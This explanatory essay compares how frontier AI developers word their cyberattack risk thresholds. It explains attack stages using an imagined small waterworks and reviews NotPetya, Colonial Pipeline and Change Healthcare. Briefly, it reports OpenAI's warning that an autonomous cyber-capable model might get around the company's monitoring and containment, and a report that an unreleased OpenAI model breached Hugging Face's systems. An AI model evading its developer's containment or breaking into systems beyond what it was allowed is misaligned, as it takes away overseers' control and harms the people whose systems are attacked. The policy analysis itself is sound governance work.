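# How AI Safety Frameworks Set Thresholds for Cyberattacks on Critical Infrastructure

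## The threshold and the terms it is built from

Microsoft rates its most capable AI models Low, Medium, High or Critical according to how much they could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The rating is part of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. A frontier safety framework like this one is a published policy in which a developer sets out which abilities of a model are dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. Microsoft may release a model rated Low or Medium under its ordinary rules, but a model rated High must undergo further review and have additional safeguards before release. A five-part sentence in an appendix defines the threshold between Medium and High.

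| Part | Microsoft's words | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker | "low-to-medium skilled actor" | Someone well short of an expert |
| The help | "meaningful uplift" | A real improvement on what the same person could do without the model |
| The attack | "highly disruptive or destructive" | One that badly interrupts a service, or badly damages data, devices or equipment |
| The target | "including on critical infrastructure" | Power, water, hospitals and the like, among other targets |
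| The examples | "novel zero-day exploit chains" and "complex malware" | Linked break-ins through flaws that nobody has had a chance to fix; malicious software with several working parts |

A model meets the threshold only if the conditions on the attacker, the help and the attack are all met. A model that helps only experts does not meet it, and neither does one that helps a beginner deface a website. The target does not have to be critical infrastructure, because Microsoft introduces it with the word "including". An attack that shut a retailer's warehouses for a month could also count. Microsoft does not define "meaningful", "highly" or "low-to-medium" for cyberattacks.

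The two examples illustrate the threshold but do not exhaust it. Microsoft introduces them with "for example" and follows them with "other tactics, techniques, and procedures", a standard security phrase for more or less everything attackers do. A model that had never found an unknown flaw could therefore still be High if it guided a mediocre attacker through a devastating attack on known flaws. On a literal reading, a model that can find unknown flaws does what the example describes but still falls short of High if only an expert can get it to find them or make use of the result.

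In practice the examples probably carry more weight than their grammar gives them, because they are things an evaluator can test. Both turn up in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), in a short list of abilities that may be strong signs that a model has crossed a cyber threshold. (The Forum is an industry body. Its members include Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.)

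At Low, a model can gather public information about security threats but cannot meaningfully plan or execute an attack. At Medium, the level just below High, it makes a low-skilled person better at simple deceptions such as phishing (false messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files) by automating tasks such as choosing targets and planning, "but not execution". This leaves a gap between Medium and High. A model that carried out ordinary break-ins at small firms from start to finish would exceed Medium because it executes attacks, but it would not clearly reach High because those attacks might not be highly disruptive.

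### The vocabulary, at a small waterworks

One imaginary target is enough to explain the technical terms: the water company of a small town.

A water company uses two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as billing, customer records and staff email. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment. At the treatment works, it reads tank levels, switches pumps and doses chlorine. If IT fails, bills go out late, but an OT failure may stop the water supply or make the water unsafe to drink.

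Staff at the waterworks connect to the office network from home through a remote-access program bought from a software firm. A programming mistake makes the program admit people it should refuse in certain circumstances. This kind of mistake is called a vulnerability, and code or a worked-out procedure that takes advantage of it is called an exploit. When the software firm learns of the mistake, it writes a correction, called a patch, and sends it to its customers. The waterworks remains vulnerable until someone there installs the patch, which may happen the same week or several years later.

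Until a program's developer, or someone else able to fix it, learns of a flaw, there is no patch to install, and even the most careful customer is exposed. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the people who would have to fix it have had zero days to do so. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the skill that finds a flaw for an attacker also finds it for a defender who wants to patch it first, so a model that is good at finding flaws is not bad in itself.

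An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits in which each gives the access that the next one needs. Intruders rarely get all the access they want from one exploit. The flaw in the remote-access program, for example, might give an intruder only a clerk's rights on a single office machine. A second exploit, against a different flaw, could turn those rights into an administrator's, and a third might give access to a machine that communicates with the pumps.

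Malware is software written to do harm, such as a program that scrambles a company's billing records until the company pays. Developers use "complex malware" without defining it. In ordinary use, it means malware with several parts, which might hide it, spread it between machines, receive remote commands and do the damage.

An intruder may not need a software flaw, because a false email can trick an employee into typing a password into a fake login page, which gives the intruder access.

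### The stages of an attack

Whatever the means, an attacker has to do things in some order. Specialists call the order a kill chain. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to write one out for the attacks they worry about, borrowing from established schemes such as the Cyber Kill Chain or MITRE ATT&CK, which maps the tactics and techniques of attackers. The schemes divide the work differently, but a simple version for the waterworks would run like this:

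1. Reconnaissance: finding out what software the company runs, who works there and how the networks connect.
2. Initial access: getting into one machine, through a flaw or through a deceived employee.
3. Privilege escalation: turning limited rights on that machine into an administrator's.
4. Lateral movement: going from machine to machine, and in this case from the office (IT) to the treatment works (OT).
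5. Effect: doing what the attacker came to do, such as stealing the records, locking them or stopping the pumps.

At most of these stages, the intruder must also avoid detection, because an operator who notices the intrusion in time can disconnect the machine.

Some stages are harder than others, which matters when judging a model. The Forum tells developers to look for bottlenecks, the steps where an attacker would otherwise get stuck, because help there makes far more difference than help elsewhere. A beginner attacking the waterworks might manage the false email alone but have no idea how to get from the office to the plant, or what to do with a pump controller once there, so a model that wrote a better email would help that person little.

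Comparing Microsoft's levels with this list makes their order clearer. The Medium level mostly covers reconnaissance and planning, plus the simpler ways of deceiving people. The two examples at High belong to later stages. Exploit chains help an attacker get in and gain rights, and complex malware helps with spreading, hiding and causing the effect. The step from Medium to High is therefore roughly from preparing an attack to carrying it out. Neither example has much to do with understanding the physical plant, which may be the hardest part of attacking a water supply, so that part has to fall under the catch-all for other techniques.

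### Where the frameworks came from

The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces them to three documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a trial version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and a primer by METR, a research organisation. Frameworks spread after governments took up the idea. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Microsoft, agreed to the voluntary commitments in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. According to the UK government's announcement, the companies also agreed that, in the most extreme circumstances, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the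 risk below the threshold. They were to set their thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025.

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* reproduces the text of the commitments, which also call for each company to explain how it decided on its thresholds and to give "specific examples of situations" in which a model would pose intolerable risk. That may be partly why Microsoft's sentence contains examples. They fit the request only loosely, because an exploit chain is a means of attack. An example of a situation would be a town left without water because a novice attacker had a model's help.

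Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), published that February, cites the Seoul commitments as its origin. By June, the Forum counted more than a dozen leading firms with their own frameworks. METR (2025) looks for several components in such policies, including capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run), limits on how people can use the model's dangerous abilities, and conditions for halting a release.

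A conditional promise ties the components together. If a model turns out to have a certain ability, the developer will take certain measures. In the Frontier Model Forum's view, this spares a company from paying for safeguards before they are needed, while making sure that it considers the dangers before they arise. The arrangement suits risks where the model adds to the danger beyond what a search engine offers, and where there is a credible path to severe, large-scale harm that may come too fast to stop or be impossible to undo. The Forum reports a growing consensus that advanced cyberattacks qualify, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and highly autonomous AI, since one cyberattack could strike several essential services at the same time.

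Microsoft revised its framework in February 2026, after the European Union had finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI and New York and California had passed laws on frontier models. The company added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks, and changed which models it checks and how often it repeats the deeper assessments. It did not change the wording of the four cyber levels, so "meaningful uplift" is no clearer than it was in 2025.

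### Four kinds of threshold

A model's ability is only one possible basis for a promise of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares it with three others that a developer could use: the computing power that went into the model, the estimated risk, and the outcome the developer wants to prevent.

**Compute thresholds** are the easiest to apply, because a developer knows how much computing power it used without testing the model. In the 2025 version of its framework, Microsoft put any model through a first round of tests if its initial training had used more than 10^26 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). The figure was not specific to cyberattacks, but models that exceeded it were screened for dangerous cyber abilities. Computing power alone is a weak indicator of danger, since better training methods can produce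 a dangerous model with less of it, and a large model may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum would therefore use such thresholds at most as a first filter. Microsoft used its figure that way, and called the link between computing power and performance imperfect. In 2026 Microsoft dropped the figure, and it now screens models that fall under the frontier rules of laws such as the EU AI Act, as well as models that it has substantially retrained.

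A **risk threshold** limits the probability of a given amount of harm. For example, a cyber threshold might be that no model may add more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance per year of a cyberattack that kills over 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. The probability is invented, but the amounts of harm are those at which the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. Risk thresholds come closest to what the public cares about, and aviation regulators use them, setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But aviation regulators have long records of failures whose causes engineers understand. AI developers have no such records, and they would also have to model how attackers and defenders respond to one another. Somebody would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which the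 Forum believes should be discussed widely and not left to developers alone.

**Capability thresholds**, the most common kind, are defined by what a model can do. Microsoft's High level is one of several that the Forum lists for cyberattacks. The Forum regards them as a compromise because they are closer to the danger than computing power is and easier to measure than risk. Their weakness is that harm also depends on who can use the model and how, which a test of the model alone will miss. The companies that write these thresholds are also the Forum's members, and a threshold in words leaves them more room for judgement than a number would. Still, the case against risk thresholds does not depend on whose interest it serves, since the records needed to estimate risk are missing.

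**Outcome thresholds** are defined by an event the developer wants to prevent, and a model reaches one if it could bring that event about. Meta's framework has one for automating a break-in, from start to finish, to a well-protected corporate-scale network. These thresholds are clearly tied to real harm, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, it is hard to write realistic scenarios that cover enough of what could go wrong, and then to test them.

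The Forum labels Microsoft's threshold "capability" and Meta's "outcome", but the labels fit imperfectly. Microsoft's threshold describes how much damage a certain kind of person could do, which is a large part of an outcome. Meta's describes something a model either can or cannot do, and an evaluator could test it by running the model in a simulated network without human help. To test Microsoft's threshold as written, the evaluator would need human attackers of modest skill, some working with the model and some without it.

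## How each company words its cyber threshold

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to have a cyber threshold that included both of the examples in Microsoft's. The Frontier Model Forum included it in a list of six members' thresholds compiled in January 2026. The threshold described a model able to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive cyberattacks, for instance by finding "novel zero-day exploit chains" or writing "complex malware". A third example was running large network intrusions that defenders would struggle to detect. The overlap is probably not a coincidence, although Microsoft does not say where its wording came from.

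Microsoft ties its examples to a person of low-to-medium skill and mentions critical infrastructure among the possible targets. Anthropic named neither an attacker nor a target. If a model halved the time a government's best hackers need to write a destructive program, Anthropic's wording could cover it because the model enhances a sophisticated destructive attack, but Microsoft's High level could not because the hackers are experts. If a model instead guided a novice through a crude attack that used unpatched flaws to stop the pumps at a waterworks for a week, it would closely match Microsoft's High level. It is doubtful that Anthropic's wording covered this second case, since the attack is not sophisticated and stopping the pumps may be disruptive without being destructive.

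Microsoft first considers help to expert attackers at the Critical level, the highest of its four. A model is Critical if it gives a low-skilled person meaningful uplift in finding and exploiting "major vulnerabilities". It is also Critical if it enables a "well-resourced and expert actor" to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets, meaning systems that their owners patch, configure well and actively defend. A model could therefore go from Medium to Critical because of what it enables the government's hackers to do, without ever meeting the description of High. Microsoft does not mention infrastructure, malware or the amount of damage in its description of Critical.

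Microsoft also describes the danger more loosely in the main text of its framework, as "significant capability uplift to an actor", with no limit on the actor's skill. In the appendix, which governs the rating, it replaces "significant" with "meaningful" and adds the limit. Microsoft does not say which adjective means more help, if they differ.

### OpenAI's formal and informal wordings

OpenAI is more concerned with the number of attacks than with who carries them out. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a trial version adopted in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical, the same names as Microsoft's top two levels. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way is to run whole operations by itself against "reasonably hardened targets". Another is to find and exploit flaws automatically, provided they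 are "operationally relevant", which presumably means useful to an attacker.

OpenAI associates this level with harm from existing kinds of attack, in numbers large enough to upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Attacks on a thousand small organisations in the same week would matter more than the shutdown of one waterworks. OpenAI also warns that a model with these skills that could act alone for long periods might get around the company's own monitoring and containment. The other five companies' thresholds do not include this danger.

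OpenAI's cyber threshold does not mention the attacker's skill or give a baseline for measuring how much a model helps. Its threshold for biological and chemical weapons, in the same document, does both. That threshold concerns help to "novice" actors, defined as people with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline is the tools available in 2021.

The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and objects that it requires automation, when models might greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. The first criticism is fair, since nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of a bottleneck a model has to remove. The second is weaker, because OpenAI introduces both of its routes with "including by". Read literally, this allows for a model that removes a bottleneck in some other way, for example by teaching hundreds of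 people to do what only a few could do before.

OpenAI described High differently in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published in December, eight months after that definition. Here High meant models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems", or that can "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into businesses or industrial sites "aimed at real-world effects". OpenAI reported that its models' scores on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. It said it would now plan as though each new model could be High.

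The December wording is looser than the formal one in some respects and stricter in others:

| | Formal definition, April 2025 | Explanation, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help to a human attacker | Counts only if it removes a bottleneck to scaling | Counts if it is meaningful |
| Flaws | Any that are operationally relevant, known or unknown | Zero-days |
| Defences | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Well defended, for the zero-day exploits |
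| Industrial targets | Not mentioned | Mentioned |
| Number of attacks | Central | Not mentioned |

A model that guided one person through a stealthy intrusion into a power company would fit OpenAI's December explanation well, but it would meet the formal definition of High only if that help could be repeated on a large scale. A model that automatically broke into thousands of offices through old, unpatched flaws would be High under the formal definition but would fit the December explanation poorly. The formal definition, which appears in the framework, is the one that binds OpenAI. The December explanation is more relevant to infrastructure and closer to Microsoft's threshold.

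A model can also meet the Critical threshold in either of two ways. In the first, a model equipped with tools finds unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and builds working exploits of "all severity levels" for them, without human intervention. In the second, it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI describes High abilities as adding to existing routes to severe harm, and Critical ones as opening a route with no precedent. It lists the hacking of military or industrial systems among the possible results of a Critical model.

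The 2025 forum post said this threshold sounded "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after setting it, OpenAI concluded that a model had met it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, names Astra as the company's first Critical model and explains the level in plainer words. It says that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to use them "without a person guiding each step".

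That explanation leaves out the range of severity and the word "critical" before "systems". It also allows for occasional human intervention, whereas the formal text specifies none. Someone who read only this public summary would think the threshold easier to reach than it is in the formal text, though OpenAI may well have judged Astra against the full text.

### Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Magic

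As of January 2026, Meta listed three cyber outcomes to prevent. Cyber 1 is an automated break-in to a corporate-scale network that follows best practice, such as full patching and multi-factor authentication. To meet Cyber 2, a model must automatically find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software "before defenders can find and patch them". The result therefore depends on how quickly defenders work, so the same model might meet Cyber 2 one year but not the next. Cyber 3 is widespread economic damage through long-running fraud and scams, which none of the other five companies lists among its cyber thresholds.

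Meta's Cyber 1 threshold requires that the networks a model can break into be well protected. A model that could break into every small-town water company in a country, but not into one well-protected corporation, would therefore fall short of it. Meta probably included this condition because attackers can often breach badly protected targets without a frontier model, so success against them is weak evidence of what the model adds. Such a model could still endanger the people who drink the water. OpenAI's High threshold has a similar condition for whole operations, but not for the automated discovery and exploitation of flaws.

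**Google DeepMind** had the shortest threshold of the six. A model reached "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gave enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. The Forum classes this as a capability threshold, but it reads more like a risk threshold, because an evaluator who took it literally would have to estimate how many more attacks would happen and how much damage they would do. Google named no specific technique that evaluators could test for instead, so the threshold could not go out of date when attackers changed their methods.

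**Amazon** was much more specific. Its threshold was "material uplift" that would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and automate the development and use of exploits for them. The threshold also required the help to go beyond what other publicly available research or tools provide. Microsoft makes a similar comparison, but in its description of how it assesses models. An evaluator could test for Amazon's threshold by recruiting people with the specified skill level and setting them a task. But the threshold did not address what an attacker does after breaking in, so it would treat a high-value vulnerability at a video-game company the same as one at a power station.

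None of these companies specifies in numbers how much help a model must give an attacker. Magic, a small developer of AI for writing software, does use numbers. Its threshold refers to a tenfold reduction in cost, and to three months and $1 million of compute. Numbers make disagreements easier to settle, because two evaluators can compare cost estimates more easily than their interpretations of "material" or "meaningful". They would still have to agree on what an attack costs without the model, which is hard to estimate because criminals don't publish what they spend.

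### What changed during 2026

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer has a cyber threshold. The version that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. The third covers AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and the fourth covers AI that automates the work of large research teams.

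Anthropic's change log, which goes back to 2023, does not list the removal of the cyber wording. Its entries from April to July 2026 cover smaller revisions, so Anthropic probably removed the wording in February 2026, when it rewrote the whole policy. The log does not list the wording's addition either, although it does list new thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. Perhaps Anthropic never gave cyber operations quite the status that the Forum's list suggests.

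The policy's definition of catastrophic risk may explain the omission. Anthropic now reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A week without water in one town falls far short of that, and even a long regional power cut might not qualify. The rewrite also changed what a threshold commits the company to. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would reduce its own models' risks to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations if other companies do not.

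Anthropic still covers cyberattacks in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which sorts models' abilities into tiers. It published the framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the framework as the document for meeting legal requirements, and the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. Cyber offence has therefore moved from a voluntary commitment, which Anthropic could drop, to a document that the law requires it to keep. When it announced the framework, Anthropic argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments as their models improved or competition grew.

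OpenAI now has two documents as well, but it kept cyber in both. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the California law and the European Union's code of practice, and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. (Microsoft's policy has the same name, which invites confusion.) OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three cyber tiers:

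- **Tier 1** covers help that people could get from public sources. It also covers "material technical assistance" to live operations that use known methods.
- **Tier 2** repeats the substance of the High threshold and adds an attacker. The model must provide "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".
- **Tier 3** repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word.

The most important change is that Tier 2 refers to small organisations. OpenAI does not say how skilled their members are, so they could be beginners or professional hackers. But the reference to size adds a human attacker with limited resources, which the earlier threshold did not include. The examples for Tier 2 also include technical novelty and long, stealthy campaigns, which brings the formal text closer to the December explanation, although industrial sites do not reappear.

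OpenAI's lowest tier, Tier 1, is also broader than Microsoft's lower levels and covers cases that fall between Microsoft's Medium and High. It includes help with a live attack that uses known methods, and OpenAI's examples include campaigns against several organisations at once. OpenAI's wording is clearer and more permissive than Microsoft's about a model that helps ordinary criminals carry out ordinary break-ins.

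The Preparedness Framework may soon change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting it. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers.) On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the breach and early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgent work on the company's safeguards. Two weeks later, while it was still rewriting the framework, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had applied its highest cyber threshold.

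### The thresholds side by side

The table compares the thresholds at which each company considers stronger measures. It leaves out Microsoft's Low and Medium levels and OpenAI's Tier 1 because they mark lesser abilities. It also leaves out OpenAI's Tier 3 because it repeats Critical. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon use the January 2026 wording, and Anthropic's entry uses wording that the company has since removed from its main policy. A dash means the company's threshold does not mention that element.

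| Threshold | Attacker | Kind of help | Target | Zero-days | Malware | Automation | Stated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, High | Low-to-medium skilled | Meaningful uplift | Any, including critical infrastructure | Example: novel exploit chains | Example: complex malware | – | Highly disruptive or destructive attack |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or expert and well resourced | Meaningful uplift for the low-skilled; new strategies for the expert | Hardened, for the expert only | "Major vulnerabilities", known or unknown | – | – | – |
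| OpenAI, High | – | Removes bottlenecks to scaling | Reasonably hardened, for whole operations | Not required | – | Whole operations, or finding and exploiting flaws | – |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Substantial uplift by removing bottlenecks | As for High | Not required | – | As for High | – |
| OpenAI, Critical | – | Model does the work itself | Hardened critical systems, or other hardened targets | Working exploits of all severity levels, in one alternative | – | Complete | – |
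| Anthropic, earlier policy | – | Significantly enhances or automates attacks | – | Example: novel exploit chains | Example: complex malware | One of two alternatives | Sophisticated destructive attack |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | – | Sufficient uplift | – | – | – | – | More expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | – | Model does the work itself | Well-protected corporate-scale network | – | – | Complete | – |
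| Meta, Cyber 2 | – | Model does the work itself | Popular, well-secured software | Critical ones, before defenders patch them | – | Discovery and exploitation | – |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | – | Fraud and scams at scale | Individuals or corporations | – | – | – | Widespread economic damage |
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Material uplift beyond public tools | – | New, high-value flaws | – | Developing and using exploits | – |

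The companies' policies contain more than the last column shows. For example, both of OpenAI's frameworks define severe harm in numbers elsewhere in the text, though the numbers differ between the two.

### How far the companies agree

The Forum sees an emerging consensus that a model becomes dangerous when it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or when it can carry out a whole attack without human intervention. It says cyber thresholds "typically include variations" on these two ideas.

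Only Microsoft's wording clearly refers to non-experts. Amazon describes a moderately skilled attacker as having the equivalent of an undergraduate education in offensive operations, which is more than most people would call limited expertise. In January 2026, the other four companies mentioned no skill level. Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote of helping or enhancing attacks, but that help could go to attackers of any skill level. The Forum says that frameworks "by and large" focus on low-skilled attackers, but the sentences it lists don't seem to support this.

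Several companies mention automation, but to different degrees. OpenAI and Meta describe attacks that a model carries out from start to finish. Anthropic offered automation as one of two alternatives, and Amazon includes the automation of one part of an attack. Microsoft mentions automation only at the Medium level, where the model partly automates some separate tasks. Google DeepMind does not mention automation.

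In January, no company's cyber threshold clearly contained both ideas, and Google DeepMind's contained neither explicitly. The Forum says its list includes only thresholds that have consensus, which should make agreement easier to find. Its report draws on discussions among experts from the member companies, who may well agree about the two dangers even though their companies' published thresholds differ. OpenAI's later documents offer some evidence for this. In May 2026 the company listed lower barriers to entry for malicious actors among its cyber risks, and Tier 2 combines automation with help to small organisations.

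The companies agree most on a third point, the discovery of unknown flaws, or zero-days. The Forum says that nearly every company treats it as a major marker, and five of the six do, if Amazon's "new" vulnerabilities count. But the frameworks use it differently. Amazon's threshold requires it, along with automation, while Meta gives it a separate threshold. Microsoft cites it, as Anthropic formerly did, as an example of how a model might help with a serious attack. OpenAI requires it only in one version of its Critical threshold. The five companies could therefore watch the same model find one serious zero-day and rate the model differently, even if they agreed on what they had seen.

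A threshold for autonomous attacks also covers some help to non-experts. If a model can carry out an entire attack from one instruction, a beginner only needs to type that instruction. A model that meets Meta's Cyber 1 would therefore probably reach Microsoft's High level too, as long as a beginner could direct it at something important. But a model can reach High without meeting Cyber 1. The model that talked a novice through stopping the waterworks' pumps would be High for Microsoft. It automated nothing, found no new flaw and faced no hardened target, so it would not meet Meta's Cyber 1 or Cyber 2, or Amazon's threshold. Its rating at OpenAI would depend on how many other novices it could help in the same way.

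## What counts as critical infrastructure, disruption and destruction

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists four developers that mention attacks on infrastructure: OpenAI, Microsoft, Magic and xAI, the company behind the Grok models. Microsoft names critical infrastructure in its High threshold but does not define it. Other developers do the same or use looser phrases, such as OpenAI's "critical systems". A definition therefore has to come from the law, and whether a small-town waterworks counts as critical infrastructure depends on the country it is in.

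The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy sorts these systems into sixteen sectors. They include energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance, but also commercial facilities, such as casinos, stadiums and shopping centres.

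The European Union has two directives, both from 2022. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive defines critical infrastructure as whatever is necessary to provide an "essential service" in eleven sectors, and leaves national governments to name the organisations concerned. The EU's AI Act uses the same definition, so a developer that sells models in Europe already has a definition to work from. The other directive, NIS2, sets cybersecurity duties and covers eighteen sectors, including postal services, waste management and some manufacturing.

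The UK government listed thirteen critical infrastructure sectors until September 2024, when it gave data centres the same status. A site or system within these sectors counts as critical only if its loss would do major damage to essential services, national security or the working of the state.

The lists agree about power stations and large hospitals, but they differ on several kinds of target that matter for AI:

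| Target | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Part of the information technology sector | Named in NIS2 | Data centres named since 2024 |
| AI laboratories | Not named, but may fit information technology | Not named, but may count as cloud providers or commercial research organisations | Not named |
| Software suppliers | Part of the information technology sector | Not named, unless they host or manage customers' systems | Not named |
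| Space systems | No sector of their own | Named | Named |
| Casinos and stadiums | Part of commercial facilities | Not named | Not named |
| A small waterworks | Part of the water sector | Normally exempt from NIS2 with under 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million | Below the 200,000-person cut-off in the 2018 cybersecurity regulations |

The last row shows why thresholds may not protect small utilities. The European and British cut-offs limit who has legal duties, but the town still needs water. A developer that copied its definition of critical infrastructure from those rules would leave out many of the targets that an attacker with modest skills is most likely to be able to damage.

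It is harder to say whether AI companies count as critical infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face might count as a cloud provider in Europe and as part of the information technology sector in America. Even so, the breach may not have been an attack on critical infrastructure in the sense most people have in mind, because nobody loses heat or water when a model repository goes down.

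A sector list and a test of consequences can give opposite answers about whether something is critical infrastructure. A wind farm belongs to the energy sector on any list, but a national grid can usually lose one with no noticeable effect. A software firm with a few dozen employees may not be on any list, even though thousands of companies install its updates. For a threshold about harm, consequences are the better guide, and a sector list is mainly useful for showing where to look.

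Microsoft can do without a precise definition of critical infrastructure because its threshold also includes attacks on other targets. A definition matters more for xAI and Magic, because damage to critical infrastructure is part of the event they describe. An evaluator applying their wording first has to decide whether a cloud provider or a payments firm qualifies.

### Interrupting, breaking, spying and stealing

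A disruptive attack interrupts a service, and a destructive one damages data, devices or equipment. The practical difference is in how the victim recovers. If an attacker floods a water utility's billing site with traffic, the site works again when the traffic stops. But an attacker who erases the billing records and the controllers that run the pumps leaves staff to restore the records from backups and repair or replace the controllers, even if they expel the intruder quickly.

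Destruction and disruption can each happen without the other. An attacker might destroy a backup controller while the main one keeps the water running, or interrupt the supply for days by making operators distrust accurate readings.

Ransomware attacks, in which criminals scramble data and demand payment for the key, can be disruptive or destructive. An attack is disruptive if the victim can recover the data with the key or a backup, and destructive if the data is permanently lost, whatever the criminals intended.

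Espionage and theft need not interrupt or damage anything. A spy can copy a water treatment plant's plans without interrupting the water supply, and so can a thief who copies its customer records, though the theft may do great harm to the customers. Microsoft's wording does not cover such attacks, however large, unless they also interrupt or damage something. This leaves a gap in the High level, because a model that helped a beginner steal a whole country's medical records would not clearly meet it.

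Attackers often do several of these things in turn. An intruder learns how to sabotage a control system by spying on it, so a defender who finds the intruder early may be unable to tell whether the goal was spying or sabotage.

### NotPetya, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

**NotPetya** was destructive malware disguised as ransomware. Victims saw a ransom demand, but paying could not recover their data. It spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017 through an update to accounting software made by a local firm, and reached companies around the world within hours. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

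The shipping company Maersk spent ten days reinstalling about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. According to the US Department of Justice, a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost systems used for surgery, radiology and cardiology for about a week. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. There is no reliable count of the people affected.

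NotPetya was highly disruptive and destructive. It spread through updates from an accounting software firm that mattered only because of its customers, which shows why software suppliers are hard to place on a list of critical infrastructure.

The attack on **Colonial Pipeline** in May 2021 did far less damage but alarmed far more people. Colonial carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals locked computers in its business network, and the company shut down the pipeline as a precaution, restarting it five days later. Drivers queued for petrol across the south-east, and many stations ran out. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department recovered roughly half of it.

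As far as anyone has shown, the attackers hit only the IT systems, and the company shut down the OT itself. The malware's direct effect was a locked office network, but the shutdown led to a fuel shortage affecting millions of people. Microsoft does not specify whether evaluators should count such indirect effects, but "highly disruptive" makes little sense unless it includes a shutdown that the victim reasonably orders in response to an attack.

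Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes prescriptions, insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. A ransomware attack took its systems offline in February 2024. Many pharmacies could not check patients' insurance, and hospitals could not get paid. Pharmacy services largely recovered in about two weeks, but some other services took months.

In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 74% of hospitals reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting approval for treatment. UnitedHealth paid a ransom of $22 million and reported costs of about $3.1 billion for 2024. The criminals also stole data on about 193 million people, more than half the US population.

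Those two numbers measure different things. The 193 million are victims of theft, and most of them did not miss a prescription. The disruption affected fewer people, and nobody has counted them, but it is why the attack fits Microsoft's wording. The case also shows that a company that works in the background and runs no pumps or turbines can be as critical as a large hospital.

### What happened in Poland

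On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

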